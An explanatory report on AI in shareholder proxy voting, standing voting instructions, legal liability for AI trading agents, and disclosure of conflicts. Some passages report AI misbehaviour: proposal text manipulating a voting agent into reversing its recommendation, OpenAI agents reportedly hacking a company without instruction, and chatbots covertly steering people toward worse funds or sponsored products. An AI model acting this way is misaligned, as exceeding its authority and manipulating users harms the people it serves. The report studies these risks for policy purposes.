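At the start of December 2026, the SEC published its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. It confirms that a manager and its client can agree that the manager will not vote at all, will only abstain, or will vote only on certain matters such as mergers, provided the client gives informed consent. The SEC encourages managers of index and quantitative funds in particular to reconsider whether they should vote. It also says that managers that hire a proxy adviser should review how the adviser handles conflicts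 of interest.

The guidance also covers mirror voting, in which a fund votes its shares in the same proportions as a company's other shareholders (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule." Two days later, he urged managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice (EconoTimes, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*).

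If index funds stop voting, proxy advisers could gain influence. Suppose shareholders vote 60 of a company's 100 shares, with index funds voting 20 and managers that follow the proxy adviser ISS voting 10. The ISS followers cast a sixth of the votes, but would cast a quarter if the index funds didn't vote. Mirror voting would have the same effect, because the index funds would split their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders.

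Abstaining can affect the outcome of a vote. Under Delaware's standard rule, many proposals need the support of a majority of the shares present, so an abstention counts like a vote against. Abstaining shares also count toward the minimum that must be present for a meeting to be valid. The SEC cites an estimate that about 3 percent of meetings would fall short of that minimum if index funds did not take part.

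### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced ISS and Glass Lewis with Proxy IQ, its own AI tool. According to Torrenzano's *Fortune* commentary *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (2026), it was the first major manager to do so. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had called the proxy advisers "incompetent." JPMorgan manages more than $7 trillion for clients, though that total includes bonds and cash, which carry no votes.

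The move had official encouragement. In a speech a day after JPMorgan's announcement, as ESG Dive noted, Daly recommended AI agents that could read hundreds of ballots and assess them against a manager's stated values at almost no cost, though he said people would need to review the output. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that Wells Fargo has also begun to use AI to guide its votes. The law firm expects voting policies to become less transparent as managers replace the advisers' standard policies with their own.

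JPMorgan has said little about how Proxy IQ works. Hall points out that somebody has to choose the principles it follows, so the bank's judgment enters through the tool's instructions instead of an adviser's report. To know who determines the votes, an outsider would need to know what those instructions say, which documents the tool reads, how often staff overrule it and which model it runs on. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati expect even in-house voting tools to rely on the major language models. If Proxy IQ does, an update by the model's provider could change how JPMorgan votes even if nobody at the bank changes the instructions.

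An in-house tool also brings back the conflict of interest that the 2004 letters addressed, because JPMorgan lends to and advises many of the companies whose directors it votes on. Nothing suggests that this has affected Proxy IQ, but the bank can no longer say that an outsider made the recommendation. Torrenzano argues that JPMorgan may have taken over the proxy advisers' role as gatekeeper.

Researchers can check some of this by comparing the votes that JPMorgan's funds disclose from before and after the switch. A sudden change across many companies would suggest that the tool or its instructions caused it, but the votes would not show why the bank chose those instructions.

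### What chatbots recommend in board contests

Estin and colleagues work at Kekst CNC, a consultancy that advises companies and activist investors on how to present their case. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in contests for board seats from 2023 to 2025, repeating the same questions at different times and from different places. Ervine (2026), in *Proxy Voting*, reports that there were nearly 50 contests and gives further results. The last column of the table shows the remaining contests, in which each side won or would have won some seats.

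| | For the company (%) | For the activist (%) | Split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four chatbots, average | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| ISS | 56 | 36 | 8 |
| Glass Lewis | 55 | 42 | 3 |
| Actual results | 59 | 14 | 27 |

The chatbots favored a complete victory for the activist much more often than shareholders did. Perplexity supported the company most often, in 41 percent of contests, and Gemini least often, in 23 percent. If the 37 percent is a simple average of the four, ChatGPT and Claude must also have been close to 41 percent. The chatbots gave different reasons for their recommendations. Claude often mentioned the experience of the activist's candidates, and Gemini cited a weak share price in nearly every recommendation for an activist.

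In 38 percent of the contests, a single chatbot changed its vote at least once when asked the same question again. Some of these reversals would cancel out across thousands of owners, but the shared tilt toward activists would remain.

The chatbots still relied on the proxy advisers. More than half of their answers named an ISS or Glass Lewis recommendation as a decisive factor, and Claude cited one in nearly every answer that favored the company. Press releases made up almost a third of the sources, while leading news organizations made up 6 percent. Companies and activists write those releases, so either side could influence the advice by publishing more of them. Estin and colleagues suggest testing whether that would work, and their firm could sell such tests.

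Kekst asked the chatbots about contests that were already over. During a live contest, an owner might ask before ISS has published its recommendation, and the chatbot would have to rely more on what the two sides had written. Kekst also gave the chatbots no voting policy. Ervine quotes the founder of an AI company, Pennant AI, who argues that the real test is whether an agent can follow a particular investor's policy. That argument is fair for a fund manager, but an individual who types "how should I vote?" will usually have no policy to supply, so the 37 percent is probably a better guide to what individuals would hear.

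### A model trained on share prices

Someone who builds a voting model from scratch has to decide what counts as a good vote. In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) judge votes by their effect on the company's share price. Their system is a combination of three standard machine-learning methods, not a chatbot. It finds patterns in tables of data, such as a company's profits, who owns it and the type of proposal shareholders are voting on.

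They started with more than 200,000 proposals at American companies between 2007 and 2024 and kept only the close votes. When everyone expects a proposal to pass, the share price already reflects the result and barely moves after the vote. Whether a proposal gets 50.5 percent or 49.5 is close to chance, so comparing narrow wins with narrow losses shows how passing a proposal affects the price.

They then trained one set of models on proposals that had passed and another on proposals that had failed. For a new proposal, the first set predicts the share's return over the three days around the vote if the proposal passes, and the second predicts the return if it fails. Both returns exclude the effect of broad market movements. The system recommends whichever outcome has the higher predicted return. If the predictions are a gain of 0.4 percent from passing and a loss of 0.2 percent from failing,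 it recommends a vote in favor.

Bakker and colleagues trained the system on earlier years and tested it on votes from 2020 to 2024. When the outcome matched its recommendation, the three-day return was about 1 percentage point higher than when it did not. For a $10 billion company, that is $100 million. Outcomes that matched Glass Lewis's recommendations brought no significant gain, and the system also did significantly better than ISS. The researchers did not have either firm's actual recommendations, so they used another scholar's reconstruction of them from investors' voting records.

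The outcomes of these close votes matched the system's recommendations 53 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for ISS and 50 percent for Glass Lewis. Bakker and colleagues conclude that shareholders recognize valuable proposals better than the advisers do but support management's proposals too often.

The 1-point gain applies only to close votes, and most votes are not close. It also depends on traders judging a proposal correctly within three days. Companies where the vote had followed the system's advice had faster growth in sales and profit margins a year later, which is some evidence that traders do judge correctly. However, if many managers adopted the system, traders would learn to predict its votes, and prices would move before the meeting.

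Owners may also want things other than a higher share price. An index fund that owns a company's rivals may gain little when that company's share price rises, and other owners may accept a lower return to reduce pollution. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge such goals and present their recommendations as a benchmark, not as voting instructions. Their system was more likely than the proxy advisers to oppose environmental and social proposals, although nobody had written a rule against them. That tendency came from the target and the data, so whoever chooses the target greatly influences the votes.

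### Copying ISS with a prompt

Hall tried to build his own version of Proxy IQ. He wrote instructions for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that summarized ISS's principles, such as holding boards accountable and tying pay to performance, and gave the model 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, its recommendations matched ISS's on more than 90 percent of them.

This suggests that a manager could reproduce much of an adviser's work for very little money, but the test covered only 35 proposals. The agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of them ISS supported. If it supported 25, a program that always answered yes would have matched it 71 percent of the time. Sonnet 4's training data might also have included some of ISS's recommendations, because the proposals came from recent years and public sources.

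Small changes in wording, such as emphasizing "stakeholder accountability" instead of "long-term shareholder value," noticeably changed how often the model agreed with ISS. Both phrases would look reasonable in a voting policy, and few clients would notice if a manager replaced one with the other. An employee who edits the wording could therefore have more influence over the votes than the committee that approved the policy.

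Hall also found that text in a proposal could mislead an agent into reversing its recommendation. The version with ISS's principles was harder to mislead than the one without them, but he still misled it once. Newer models may resist better. The weakness matters because people who write proposals want a particular result, and they would have some influence over any agent that reads their proposals.

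Hall argues that if three AI systems came to control most proxy votes, companies and activists would study those systems instead of persuading shareholders. They already tailor their arguments to ISS and Glass Lewis. With an AI model, they could privately test thousands of versions of a proposal before submitting one.

### Standing instructions to vote with the board

Individual investors can now leave their votes to the company. An owner gives a standing voting instruction once, and it applies at every later meeting until the owner changes it. Skadden, a law firm, notes that the SEC asked for comments on the idea in 2010. In September 2025 the SEC's staff told Exxon Mobil that they would not recommend legal action if the company invited individual shareholders to have their shares voted as the board recommends. This was the first time the staff had allowed a company to do this, according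 to Sidley (2025).

Exxon's shareholders can apply the standing instruction to every vote, or to everything except mergers and contested board elections. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) lists the safeguards that the SEC's staff relied on: shareholders have to opt in, the company must remind them every year, and they can override the instruction before a meeting or leave the program. Willkie (2025) adds that Exxon falls under New Jersey law, which allows such instructions to run indefinitely. Companies elsewhere have to check their own state's law.

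Few companies used these programs in the 2026 voting season, but that may change. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the SEC's staff sent similar letters to Goldman Sachs on September 28 and Tesla on September 29, and said that any company could rely on Tesla's letter if it ran its program the same way. Tesla's shareholders can enroll at any time of year. Tesla also envisions "hubs" where investors could sign up for several companies' programs at once. A hub's operator would decide which programs investors see.

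Companies want these votes because individuals leave most of their shares unvoted but usually support management when they do vote. Persuading them is expensive. CFi.CN's *SEC批准特斯拉自动投票计划 活动人士担忧* (2026) reports that Tesla spent more than $2 million on it for its last two annual meetings. Lambert's *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (2026) reports that the program could soon matter a great deal at Tesla, which has a delayed annual meeting ahead and might ask shareholders to approve a merger with SpaceX.

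### How enrollment could change a close vote

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. Institutions own 70 million and vote 77 percent of them, while individuals own 30 million and vote 30 percent, which is close to actual turnout. A shareholder proposes limiting executive pay, and the board opposes the proposal. It gets 55 percent of the institutions' votes and 30 percent of the individuals'.

| Millions of votes | For the limit | Against |
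|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 29.6 | 24.3 |
| Individuals | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Total without the program | 32.3 | 30.6 |
| Total with a tenth of individuals' unvoted shares enrolled | 32.3 | 32.7 |

Without the program, the proposal passes with 51.4 percent. Individuals leave 21 million shares unvoted. If the owners of a tenth of those shares enroll, the board gains 2.1 million votes and the proposal fails with 49.8 percent. In general, the program reverses a result that went against the board when

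*s* > (*F* − *A*)/*U*,

where *F* and *A* are the votes for and against the proposal, *U* is the number of unvoted shares belonging to individuals, and *s* is the fraction of them that enroll. Here *s* has to exceed 8.5 percent. If all 21 million shares were enrolled, the proposal would need 73 percent of the institutions' votes to pass.

The one-sided instruction, rather than higher turnout alone, defeated the proposal. If the same 2.1 million shares had split 30 to 70, like those of other individuals, the proposal would have passed by about 950,000 votes. However, people who choose to enroll probably trust the board more than other individuals do, so many of them might have voted with the board anyway.

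Most votes are nowhere near this close, so boards usually win without help. A program can still make a board's victory look more convincing. In 2025, about a third of the votes at Goldman opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. If those holders had all voted with the board, support would have risen from 67 to 75 percent. ISS expects a company to respond to shareholders' objections when support for its pay plan falls below 70 percent, so the extra votes could have spared Goldman that pressure.

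Individuals hold roughly 30 percent of Goldman's shares. The bank also plans to promote its program to current employees and former partners, who together own more than 7.6 percent of the stock. Employees may hesitate to opt out of supporting the people who set their pay, although the program doesn't require them to join.

### Who can offer a different instruction

James McRitchie, an investor who often submits shareholder proposals, called the approved design "blatantly one-sided." He wants shareholders to be able to write standing instructions around their own priorities, such as limits on executive pay. On October 8, 2026, the SEC's staff answered that companies don't have to offer an alternative to voting with the board. They also said a program could let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations, with certain caveats. The third party might be a proxy adviser, a campaign group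 or the provider of an AI model, but the company would decide whether to include it.

Owners keep more control under these programs than clients had over Schwab's mandatory cash holding. They choose to join, they know how their shares will be voted, and they can leave. But a standing instruction covers proposals that nobody has written yet. Someone who enrolls because they like Tesla's cars could be voting for a merger several years later. Annual reminders help only those who read them, and few Vanguard investors have used the option to choose a voting policy.

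The SEC has also proposed to give companies more authority over votes by withdrawing the federal rule that requires them to include qualifying shareholder proposals on their ballots. The September 2026 proposal would leave the matter to state law and companies' own documents. *SEC proposes to end shareholder vote oversight, a blow to reformers* (Kerber, 2026) describes this as part of a broader shift of power from investors to managers.

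Some shareholders might then raise proposals at the meeting itself. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would let companies use discretion more often when they vote on such proposals with the proxies shareholders sent them. Shareholders could opt out. Unlike Exxon's program, this would be a true default because it would apply to people who had chosen nothing.

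Most individuals vote their shares through brokers. In November the shareholder group As You Sow pressed Robinhood to give its customers more voting choices, according to EconoTimes' *As You Sow Presses Robinhood To Expand Proxy Voting Choices* (2026). Robinhood could offer standing instructions from many sources, or let a customer's AI agent fill in the ballot. Until it does, a customer who lets an agent choose shares still has to vote them personally or enroll in a company's program.

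## Who is legally responsible for an agent's investment decisions

When an agent makes a bad trade, the owner bears the loss unless somebody else broke a legal duty. In US law, most duties about investment choices fall on investment advisers and brokers. Congress had defined both by 1940, long before software could fill either role. A company that shapes an agent's decisions but fits neither definition may owe the owner very few duties.

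### What advisers and brokers owe

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone who is in the business of advising others about securities and is paid for it. Under SEC guidance from 1987, people are in that business if they call themselves advisers, charge separately for advice, or recommend specific investments more than rarely. An adviser is a fiduciary, so it must give advice that suits the client's goals and circumstances, and it must either remove its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to consent. These duties also apply to unregistered advisers, and a contract cannot waive them.

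A broker carries out trades for other people. Its main duty on investment choices comes from Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020. When a broker recommends a trade, a strategy or a type of account to a retail customer, it must act in the customer's best interest and not put its own first. SEC examiners check whether brokers weighed costs and reasonable alternatives, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). The rule doesn't apply to trades that customers choose on their own, but the broker must still seek a good price, keep records and supervise its business.

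Much therefore depends on what counts as a recommendation. The SEC considers whether a message could reasonably be seen as a call to act and how closely the broker tailored it to the customer. In 2023, state securities regulators proposed a broader test. Under their proposal, a broker that used any method to "feature or promote" a security to a retail customer would be recommending it (quoted in Robinhood's response, 2023). A watchlist that Robinhood curates for agents could count as a recommendation under that test.

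### One harmful trade, party by party

Suppose a 64-year-old moves $5,000 into an agent account, tells the agent the money is for retirement next year, and turns off trade approval. The agent runs on an outside company's model and follows a strategy the owner copied from a stranger. It spends $4,000 on options that expire worthless within a week.

**The owner** initially bears the whole loss. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites the Duke law professor Deborah DeMott, who holds that an AI system cannot be an "agent" in the legal sense. The software can't owe the owner a duty, so the owner can recover money only from a person or a company.

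**The broker** had to check the customer's finances and experience before allowing options trading, even if, as it will argue, it only hosted the agent and recommended nothing. In 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million for several failures, including poor supervision of software that approved unqualified customers for options trading. If the broker approved this owner carelessly, the owner could argue that the account should never have held options.

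The owner would have a stronger case if the agent were built into the broker's app, because the broker would have chosen the available models and supplied the tools and data. If the agent proposed an options trade in reply to a message about retirement, a customer could easily take that for the broker's own recommendation.

The model provider fits part of the Advisers Act's definition of an investment adviser, because it takes payment and its model names specific investments every day. The Act exempts publishers, but in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court limited that exemption to impersonal advice, and a model responds to one person's description of their finances. The provider's best argument is that it sells a general-purpose tool, just as a spreadsheet company does not become an adviser when a customer uses its software to plan a portfolio. This argument is weaker if the provider markets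 its product for choosing investments.

If the provider is not an adviser, the owner could sue it for negligence, but courts in many states reject such claims when the loss is purely financial and the two sides have no special relationship. Providers' terms of use also typically cap the damages a customer can collect.

**The strategy's author** is not an adviser if the strategy was free. An author who charges can probably rely on *Lowe* if every buyer gets the same text. In that case, the Supreme Court let Christopher Lowe sell an investment newsletter even though he had lost his adviser registration after criminal convictions. But in 2006 the SEC found that Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher, had acted as an unregistered adviser because subscribers could have its recommended trades placed in their accounts automatically. A paid strategy page that thousands of agents read and act on looks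 more like Weiss's service than Lowe's newsletter.

A customer who proves a breach might still not recover the $4,000. Regulation Best Interest gives customers no right to sue. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients suing under the Advisers Act can cancel the contract and recover fees, but not their investment losses. Customers usually take brokers to arbitration run by FINRA, where they can bring claims under state law. FINRA has no authority over a model provider that is not a broker.

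An agent could also break the law while trading. It might place orders and cancel them to move a price, which is illegal spoofing only if whoever placed the orders intended to cancel them. According to LexBlog, the regulator of US futures markets has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but it is unclear how that would apply to an agent acting on its own logic. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Joseph Hall responds to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. He asks what could replace proof of intent if no person is behind a financial crime.

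### Robinhood's position

Under its terms, Robinhood neither advises customers nor recommends investments. It classes the agent account as self-directed and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours." Yet in its May launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) wrote that the product "operates differently from traditional self-directed investing." Both descriptions are fair, since the customer authorizes the trading and the agent picks the trades. But the rules for self-directed accounts assume the customer does both.

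Robinhood also disclaims any role in supervising or recommending agents. Whether it recommended them matters most under Regulation Best Interest. The disclaimer is useful evidence that Robinhood made no recommendation, but it could not cancel a duty that Robinhood had already triggered, because federal law voids contract terms that waive compliance with the securities laws. The disclaimer also describes "third-party AI agents" that customers connect, although Robinhood prints it on the page that advertises the agents inside its own app.

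Robinhood's automated investing service, which belongs to a subsidiary registered with the SEC, does accept an adviser's duties. By late April it managed $1.6 billion for more than 285,000 customers, according to The Information. If the service had put most of a client's retirement money into one-week options, it would almost certainly have breached its fiduciary duty. A customer who moves money from the service to an agent account at Robinhood loses that protection.

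Robinhood's chief legal counsel, Daniel Gallagher, has complained that AI companies can give personalized investment advice under lighter rules than brokers and advisers. He told FINRA's annual conference that sending investors to third parties for advice is "not good policy," according to PaymentsJournal's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Buy Stocks for Users*. Robinhood would gain if its new competitors faced the same rules, but it also earns money when customers bring those companies' agents to its platform.

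### The letter to the SEC

On June 23, 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions about AI agents that trade (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The eight signers complained that AI developers had operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework." They also warned that training data could tilt models toward certain companies or products, and encouraged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest.

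The most important questions for liability concern the developer and the broker:

- When must an agent or its developer register as a broker or adviser?
- Must the agent, or whoever provides or controls it, act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts, keep records or accept fiduciary duties?
- What liability do developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors?
- Does a customer's choice of an outside agent reduce the broker's own obligations?

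The answers need to be considered together, because if using an outside agent relieves the broker of any duty over investment choices and the developer does not have to register, nobody has to check that a trade suits the owner. The letter also asks whether the SEC has enough authority to deal with these risks or needs new legislation.

The lawmakers asked for a reply by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reported that no public answer had appeared by August 13. The SEC may have replied privately. It doesn't have to answer, because the signers are in the minority and the letter is not a subpoena.

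Atkins had come closest to an answer before the letter arrived. In his May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy." That statement covers an agent that a broker builds and offers to customers. The blog post points out that the statement does not settle who deployed an agent when one company supplied the model, another supplied the account, and the customer connected them.

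SEC staff have also left the matter open. Brian Daly acknowledged in February that it was unresolved whether AI tools count as investment advice or require registration, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that by October he was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, which suggests that none was close. LexBlog expects the SEC to decide who the adviser is through individual enforcement cases, which could take years to litigate.

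The SEC may first change its definition of a broker for crypto software. In April, its staff issued a statement on when certain software interfaces require registration, and Atkins wants the agency to consider formal rules. If those rules exempt software that only prepares a trade for the user to approve, developers of AI agents would probably ask for the same treatment. An agent that trades without approval would be harder to fit into such an exemption.

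### FINRA's position

FINRA says its existing rules are technology-neutral and still apply when brokers use AI. In *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA gives the example of Rule 3110, which requires a broker to have a supervisory system suited to its business. It also warns that agents may exceed the user's "actual or intended scope and authority." In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January post, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, includes trade execution among the uses that brokers are starting to explore. He adds that the post creates no new requirements.

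FINRA went further in its 2027 report, published on December 7. It suggested that firms keep detailed logs of what agents do, give someone clear authority to shut the agents down, and keep them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. A quarter of FINRA's member firms had told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

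That last suggestion makes sense for a broker's own office software, but not for a customer's trading agent, which is useless without access to trading. FINRA's advice is mostly about how brokers use AI in their own work, so it helps little with the $4,000 options trade if the customer brought the agent. However, Rule 3110 is broad enough that FINRA could still ask how a broker supervises orders from such agents.

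### Britain and the European Union

In the EU, a firm that gives personal recommendations or manages a client's portfolio must check that each investment suits the client's knowledge, finances, goals and ability to bear losses. Under a 2017 regulation, automating the service does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this check. In 2024 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reminded firms that their management remains responsible for decisions made with AI. A firm with these duties could hardly justify the options trade for someone retiring next year.

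A broker that only carries out orders has lighter duties. For options, it must ask whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If not, it must warn the client, who can still go ahead. The broker can skip this check for ordinary shares that a client orders on their own initiative. A German owner who connects an assistant to Scalable Capital might therefore get only a warning, unless regulators decide that one of the companies is managing the portfolio.

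New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, make software companies liable for defects without proof of negligence. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help this owner either.

In Britain, managing other people's investments as a business without authorization is a crime, so a model provider has more reason to avoid being classed as a manager. Authorized firms are also subject to the Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in 2023. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, even when they recommend nothing. A British broker that let agents trade options without approval would have to consider how customers could lose money, and could not rely solely on having made no recommendation. The duty therefore suits a company that only hosts agents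 better than Regulation Best Interest does.

The FCA has chosen to rely on these existing rules instead of writing special ones for AI. In January 2026 it opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance, including agents that act for consumers. A 2024 survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, which Better Markets cites, found that more than half of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decisions but very few were fully autonomous. The survey covered firms' own systems, not customers' agents.

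### How duties limit control

A company that owes the owner of the money no duty can profit from steering an agent's investments at less legal risk than an adviser can. Suppose a fund company pays to have a model mention its products more often. An adviser that concealed such a payment would breach its duty of loyalty, and the SEC would not have to prove that the adviser meant to harm anyone. A company with no duty to the owner usually commits securities fraud only if it deliberately or recklessly misleads people, and silence alone is often not enough. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against such a company for undisclosed paid promotion.

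The Schwab case gives a rough idea of how much deterrence a duty provides. Schwab's gains from its robo-adviser's cash holdings were about $46 million, and it paid $187 million in all. If *p* is the chance of being caught, a firm that cares only about money expects to profit from the same conduct when

46 − 187*p* > 0,

or when *p* is below about 25 percent. This ignores damage to the firm's reputation. For a company that owes no duty, the expected penalty is close to zero and steering pays at almost any chance of being caught.

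A legal duty also makes hidden influence over an agent's investments more likely to be discovered. Registered advisers must keep records and open them to SEC examiners, who can ask about conflicts of interest before any client complains. Influence that an owner could not detect from one account may be obvious from the firm's contracts.

### The case against broad liability

Liability could make cheap advice unprofitable. The average Robinhood agent account holds about $1,250, so a typical robo-adviser's fee of 0.25 percent would bring in about $3 a year. One successful claim for the $4,000 options loss would use up a year's fees from 1,280 accounts. If companies withdrew the service because of this, many owners would go back to investing alone. Simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that people with few stocks and little savings could then lose a lot.

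High fixed costs would also favor large companies. A compliance program that costs $2 million a year adds $2 per customer for a firm with a million customers and $200 for a firm with 10,000. That $200 would equal 16 percent of the average agent account each year. The few model providers and platforms whose influence worries regulators could afford the program more easily than any new competitor.

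Many in the industry want regulators to hold AI to no higher standard than people, and participants at a May meeting with US financial regulators asked for this, according to FSOC's *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026). Daly has said that fear of liability is slowing the use of AI in investment management, though Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) quotes him as adding that the problems "should not be insurmountable." Britain has loosened its rules on helping people who cannot afford full advice. Since April 2026, authorized firms there have been able to suggest products to groups of customers in similar circumstances without assessing each person in full.

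Better Markets takes the opposite view, that the firm that deploys an agent should answer for everything the agent does. It expects courts to impose something close to strict liability after a major failure. Its main example is a Canadian tribunal's ruling that Air Canada had to honor a refund policy its chatbot had invented. The airline had put the chatbot on its own website, so the case better supports holding a broker responsible for an agent built into its platform than for one a customer connects.

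Better Markets also favors joint liability, under which every company in the chain shares responsibility and has a reason to check the others. But a small company that sells a $5 monthly data feed could not insure itself against the losses of thousands of agent accounts and might stop selling to them.

Much of this cost comes from making companies pay for losses. Even human advisers do not normally have to do this, and one who gave careful, honest advice is not liable just because the market fell. A duty of loyalty costs a company much less to meet, because the company already knows who pays it.

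## Disclosure, neutrality and other ways to limit control

Disclosure is often the first remedy that lawmakers try. A full disclosure rule for AI agents would require model providers and platforms to report payments from anyone whose products the agent can buy. Platforms would also publish their default settings and the date of every change. Trade confirmations would record which version of the model picked the investment. People who write popular agent policies would show their followers the current text and past versions. Anyone who votes shares for other people would publish the votes.

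Recent proposals cover only parts of this list. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), recommends that companies disclose referral fees, affiliate deals and revenue sharing that could influence an agent. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft Senate bill (Warner, 2026), would require an agent to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. These records would list the agent's purchases but not the options it passed over.

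The closest precedent is Form N-PX, which US funds have had to file with the SEC every year since 2004. It lists how they voted on each proposal in the 12 months to June. The heads of Fidelity and Vanguard opposed the rule because they expected activists to use the filings to pressure fund managers. The filings let researchers compare the Big Three, but comparison was slow because funds could use almost any layout until 2024, when the SEC began requiring a standard, machine-readable format. The Big Three still back nearly everything management proposes, even though their votes are published.

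A similar form for agents could report how much new money each version of a model put into each fund. Few owners would read it, but rival fund companies would, as would researchers checking whether a provider's new partner had begun to attract more money. Platforms might object that traders could use the figures to anticipate agents' orders, but publishing them after a delay would prevent most of that. Form N-PX appears two to 14 months after the votes it covers, and a similar delay would still reveal a tilt that lasts for years.

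### Whether people act on a disclosed conflict

Telling owners about a conflict of interest protects them only if they adjust for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed how much a jar was worth and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers with better information suggested a value, and some of them earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. As a result, the advisers earned more with disclosure than without it, and the guessers earned less.

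Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow bad advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers recommended the worse draw because they stood to gain from it. Of the people who got this advice, 52 percent followed it when the adviser did not disclose the conflict of interest and 81 percent when the adviser did. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt that refusing it would amount to calling the adviser corrupt. They were less likely to follow it if they chose in private, had time to think or heard about the conflict from someone else.

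Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying.

An owner has no reason to worry about insulting software, so a conflicted AI agent might be easier to refuse than a conflicted person. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found no sign that disclosure helped there either. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index but charged different fees. If an investor puts in *x* each period, pays a commission β on each purchase and loses a fraction α of the final value to a management fee, the payout is proportional to

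(*x* − β)(1 − α).

Suppose one fund charges a $1 commission per purchase and a 4 percent management fee at the end, while the other charges $4 and 1 percent. Someone who invests $100 per period ends up with the same amount in either fund. Someone who invests $50 does better with the low commission, and someone who invests $200 does better with the low management fee, however the market performs. Most people would need a calculator to work out which fund is better for them.

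A chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when told to promote that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when told to promote the worse one. The effects were about the same when people were told that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest. Human advisers who stood to earn a commission also moved people toward the worse fund, but by significantly less.

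Labels on individual products do little better. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Sponsored titles were chosen by 22.4 percent of people using an ordinary search page that ranked them near the top, and by 61.2 percent of those using a chatbot that actively promoted them. Adding a warning and "Sponsored" labels to the chatbot reduced this to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer people (40.7 percent) chose a sponsored title, but participants' accuracy at identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9 to 9.5 percent.

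Software may respond to labels more than people do. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites research in which AI shopping agents penalized products labeled "Sponsored" but favored those the platform endorsed. A platform could exploit this by selling endorsements instead of advertisements, so a disclosure rule would have to cover both.

The better argument for disclosure is that it changes how the disclosing companies behave. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosure has worked in other fields, such as health and safety warnings, it has more often changed what companies do than what readers do. A provider might turn down a payment that it would have to report to rivals and journalists. Sah (2023) argues in *The paradox of disclosure* that policy should shift from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them.

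### What neutrality could mean

Neutrality rules forbid some kinds of steering outright, but "neutrality" can mean several things. A ban on payment for placement would stop anyone from paying to have a product recommended, listed first or made the default. A rule that rival products be treated equally would stop a firm from ranking its own fund above an identical one. A rule that clients be treated equally would require the same recommendation for two people with the same finances and goals. GPT-5.2 gave different recommendations to men and women whose finances and goals were the same.

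A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. GPT-5.2 named Vanguard's products about twice as often as BlackRock's iShares, apparently without payment from either company. A ban on paid placement would not affect this imbalance, but a rule requiring equal treatment might.

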